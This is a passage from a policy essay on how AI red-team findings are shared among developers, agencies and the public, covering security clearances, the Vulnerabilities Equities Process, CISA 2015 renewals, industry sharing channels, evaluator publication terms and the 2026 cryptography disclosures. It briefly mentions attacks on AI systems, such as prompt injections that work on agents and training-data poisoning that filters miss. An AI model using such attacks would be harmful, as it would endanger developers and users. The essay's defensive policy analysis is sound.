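With rare exceptions, the United States gives clearances only to its own citizens. A foreign citizen with special expertise can sometimes get limited access, but not to top-secret information. Requiring a clearance would therefore exclude many AI researchers. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, estimated that in 2022, 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree isn't the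 same as citizenship, and some of those researchers have since become Americans. Still, a company that let only cleared staff work on a fix could exclude the engineer who knew the system best.

A cleared engineer would also have trouble making the repair alone if the company follows RAND's two-person rule for such changes. If the second person has no clearance, the engineer can't explain the reason for the change, so the second person must either refuse it or approve it without understanding why it's needed.

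The usual solution is to write the report in two parts. The secret part covers how the agency knows that a particular foreign service uses this kind of attack. The unclassified part contains the finding that a former contractor's account can read the weights and the instruction to close that account. Developers need only this part for most repairs. The agency should write both parts at the same time, since declassifying a finished report can be slow. The developer can also get a few security staff and engineers cleared before the exercise starts.

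The NSA's proposals for AI research on code-breaking show how much further secrecy could go. Reuters cites an unnamed source who said that some non-American cryptographers might see their own work classified and lose the right to read it (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal rules. If an agency treated red-team results the same way, a foreign engineer could help the testers reproduce an attack and then not be allowed to read the report on it.

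### When an agency wants to keep the flaw

An intelligence agency could use the remote-access flaw to get into foreign networks that run the same software, but only until the maker fixes it. The US government decides whether to tell the maker about such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published the rules in a charter in November 2017.

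An agency that finds a flaw must submit it for review if it is new and not publicly known. The NSA administers the process and has one business day to notify the other agencies. They then have five business days to say whether they agree with the recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. If they disagree, their experts have seven more to settle the matter or present options to a review board, which includes intelligence, military and civilian departments. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how useful it is for spying. If members can't agree, they vote.

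If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it aims to tell the maker within another seven business days. Added together, the stages take:

1 + 5 + 7 + 7 = 20 business days, or four weeks.

That doesn't include any wait for the board to meet, or the time the maker needs to write and distribute a fix. If the government keeps the flaw secret, the board reconsiders that decision every year.

The government says it discloses most of the flaws it considers, but outsiders have little means of checking this. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, including ten they had considered in earlier years. It did not report how many they kept secret, so readers can't calculate the disclosure rate.

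Most of what a red team finds would never enter this process. The charter excludes badly configured systems, so the agency could report the forgotten account without asking anyone. It isn't clear how the process would treat a weakness in a model's learned behaviour. A prompt injection that worked on every company's agents would be valuable to a spy, but the charter was written for ordinary software and hardware.

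The charter also allows options between full disclosure and silence. The government can tell people how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, for example by advising them to turn off one feature of the remote-access software. A developer could ask its agreement with the agency to include at least this kind of advice, along with a promise to disclose every flaw in the developer's own software. The agency might refuse the second request, but it is better for the developer to learn that before the exercise.

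A private red team does not have to submit its discoveries to the process, so its contract can require it to report them to the developer and the software's maker. That is a good reason to have private testers examine suppliers' products even when an agency runs the rest of the exercise. Zero-day cards protect only flaws the agency already has, not those the testers discover during the exercise.

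### Leaks, lawsuits and competition law

Developers have their own reasons to restrict what testers learn. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It describes a vicious circle in which developers limit access because they fear security breaches, and outside evaluators then lack the information to do their work well. The risks it lists include stolen logins, accidental exposure, and access that persists. It recommends giving evaluators access only to what they need, and for a limited time.

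Google supported the project, which excluded government testers. An agency's copy of a red-team report can also leak, so the developer and the agency should agree in advance on who keeps copies and when to destroy them.

A written report can also end up in court. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to turn over a security firm's report on its data breach to customers who were suing it. A developer's lawyers might therefore prefer a spoken briefing to a written record that the company knew about a weakness for six months without fixing it. That would make the weakness harder to fix, because engineers need the details in writing.

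The main US protection for companies that share such information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015 (not to be confused with the agency CISA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies can share information about cyber threats with each other and the government without being liable, the sharing doesn't count as an antitrust violation, and the shared information is exempt from federal and state disclosure rules. Companies must remove personal information before sharing.

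The law protects only the act of sharing, so a customer could still sue over the weakness itself. It doesn't specifically address AI. A stolen password or a software flaw fits its definitions fairly well, but it's less clear whether a poisoned dataset or a new jailbreak does. The law also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use, so a developer that wanted to warn competitors about a distillation campaign would have to consider whether the campaign involved anything more, such as fraud or stolen logins.

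Companies can't be sure that the law will be in force when they need it:

| Date | What happened to the law |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | It expired |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress renewed it until 30 January 2026 |
| Early 2026 | It lapsed for several days, and Congress then extended it to 30 September |
| Autumn 2026 | A stopgap measure kept it in force until 11 December |
| 8 December 2026 | House members introduced a spending bill that would extend it again |

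A 26-week exercise that began in September 2025 would have run through the first two lapses. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says the short renewals make it hard for companies to plan information sharing for the long term. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended to 2035.

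The Trump administration also wants a multiyear renewal. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Paul insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, notes that Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate next year. That may make a longer renewal easier, but the latest House bill is another temporary measure that would fund the government only until 19 March.

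A developer and an agency can replace some of the law's protections with a confidentiality agreement, but competing companies can't exempt themselves from antitrust law by agreement. Still, the fear of violating it may be somewhat exaggerated. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Telling a competitor about forgotten accounts should be fairly safe, but agreeing with that competitor to delay both companies' next models until they had fixed the problem would be much riskier.

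### Ways to warn other developers

| Channel | Who runs it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The red team and the control group | The exact details of one company's weaknesses |
| Anonymised lessons | Whoever runs the exercise programme | Mistakes that several companies probably make |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The AI industry | Attacks on models and their safeguards |
| AI information-sharing centre (proposed) | The Department of Homeland Security would set it up | Warnings about attackers, from companies and from agencies |
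| Clearinghouse under the June 2026 order | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Flaws in software that many organisations use |

The finding from day 40 would have to go through at least two of these channels. The remote-access flaw belongs in the clearinghouse, if the government decides to disclose it. The NSA would then be helping to get flaws fixed through the clearinghouse while also administering the process that lets agencies keep flaws secret. The forgotten account would make a good anonymised lesson, which is to check whether former contractors can still read your model weights. Another developer could act on that the same day without knowing where it came from.

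Lessons about AI itself are harder to anonymise. A warning that a trick defeats a data filter is only useful if it describes the filter, and there are so few frontier developers that staff at a competitor may recognise whose filter it is.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members can share findings without waiting for the government. But the agreement covers only members, and each company decides what to tell the others, so a developer might report an attack that affects everyone's models but not an embarrassing vulnerability in its own network.

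Members can also share defences. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for nuclear misuse that the company developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department. Anthropic said it would share the approach through the forum so other developers could build something similar. A company can describe a defence like this without admitting a weakness.

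Banerjee and Aarne propose an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, modelled on those in banking and other industries, to connect developers and data centre operators with national security agencies. Its advantage over the forum is that agencies could contribute what they know about foreign attackers, but companies may share less with it for fear of what the agencies will do with the information.

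The government already has an automated system for sending out signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. The Congressional Research Service explains that these signs are unclassified, although some come from classified operations. A list of malicious addresses can go directly into a company's security software, but if a red team discovers that managers approve changes to training data without looking at them, somebody has to persuade the managers to behave differently.

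### What independent evaluators may publish

All these channels keep the findings among companies and officials. In late 2026, two developers gave outside evaluators more freedom to share their findings with the public. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

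OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements are not red-team exercises, but their terms could be useful for one. A redaction could remove the name of the forgotten account but keep the statement that the testers reached the weights. Delaying publication is sensible while engineers make repairs, but the delay needs a limit. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days before they publish, which puts some pressure on a slow company.

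An agency is unlikely to accept publication on METR's terms, because the report could reveal the agency's methods. It could still allow an independent evaluator with a security clearance to publish a few facts: that the exercise took place, which parts of the pipeline it covered, and how many serious findings remained unfixed six months later. The number of unfixed findings would be the most useful, because publishing it would make it harder to leave known flaws in place, as some Pentagon weapon programmes did.

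### The cryptography findings of 2026

The biggest known disclosure between AI developers and the government in 2026 went from the developers to the government. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

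VandeHei reports that private talks had been going on since the summer and that the companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI about their progress. Reuters' sources say all three paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November.

On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said publicly that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The same day, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible, since a weakness can be serious without being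 easy to exploit yet, but a reader who saw only one of them could be misled.

None of the statements named the affected algorithms. Instead, the NSA told the operators of sensitive government networks which encryption methods to remove and urged them to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process also allows this middle course of recommending a remedy without disclosing the flaw.

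*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticised the result. NIST is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, but it published only one short statement, late on 3 December, with no technical details. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Everyone else had to work from hints. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price.

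Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was with ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI could repair its own product in a day and then tell people about it, but the affected cryptography can't be repaired centrally, so everyone who uses it has to switch to something else. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone, don't expect to finish switching their own systems until the first half of 2027. If they had published their methods at once, attackers could have started work months before most organisations were ready.

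A red team could face the same choice if it discovered a way of poisoning training data that no developer's filters could catch. Every developer would need to know, but none could fix the problem quickly, and the risk of a leak would grow with each person told. The cryptography case suggests telling people what to change before telling them why. That works only if an alternative already exists, as post-quantum standards did, but researchers know of no method for detecting some kinds of poisoned data.

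The pause on research is harder to defend than the silence about methods. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work. But one of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.
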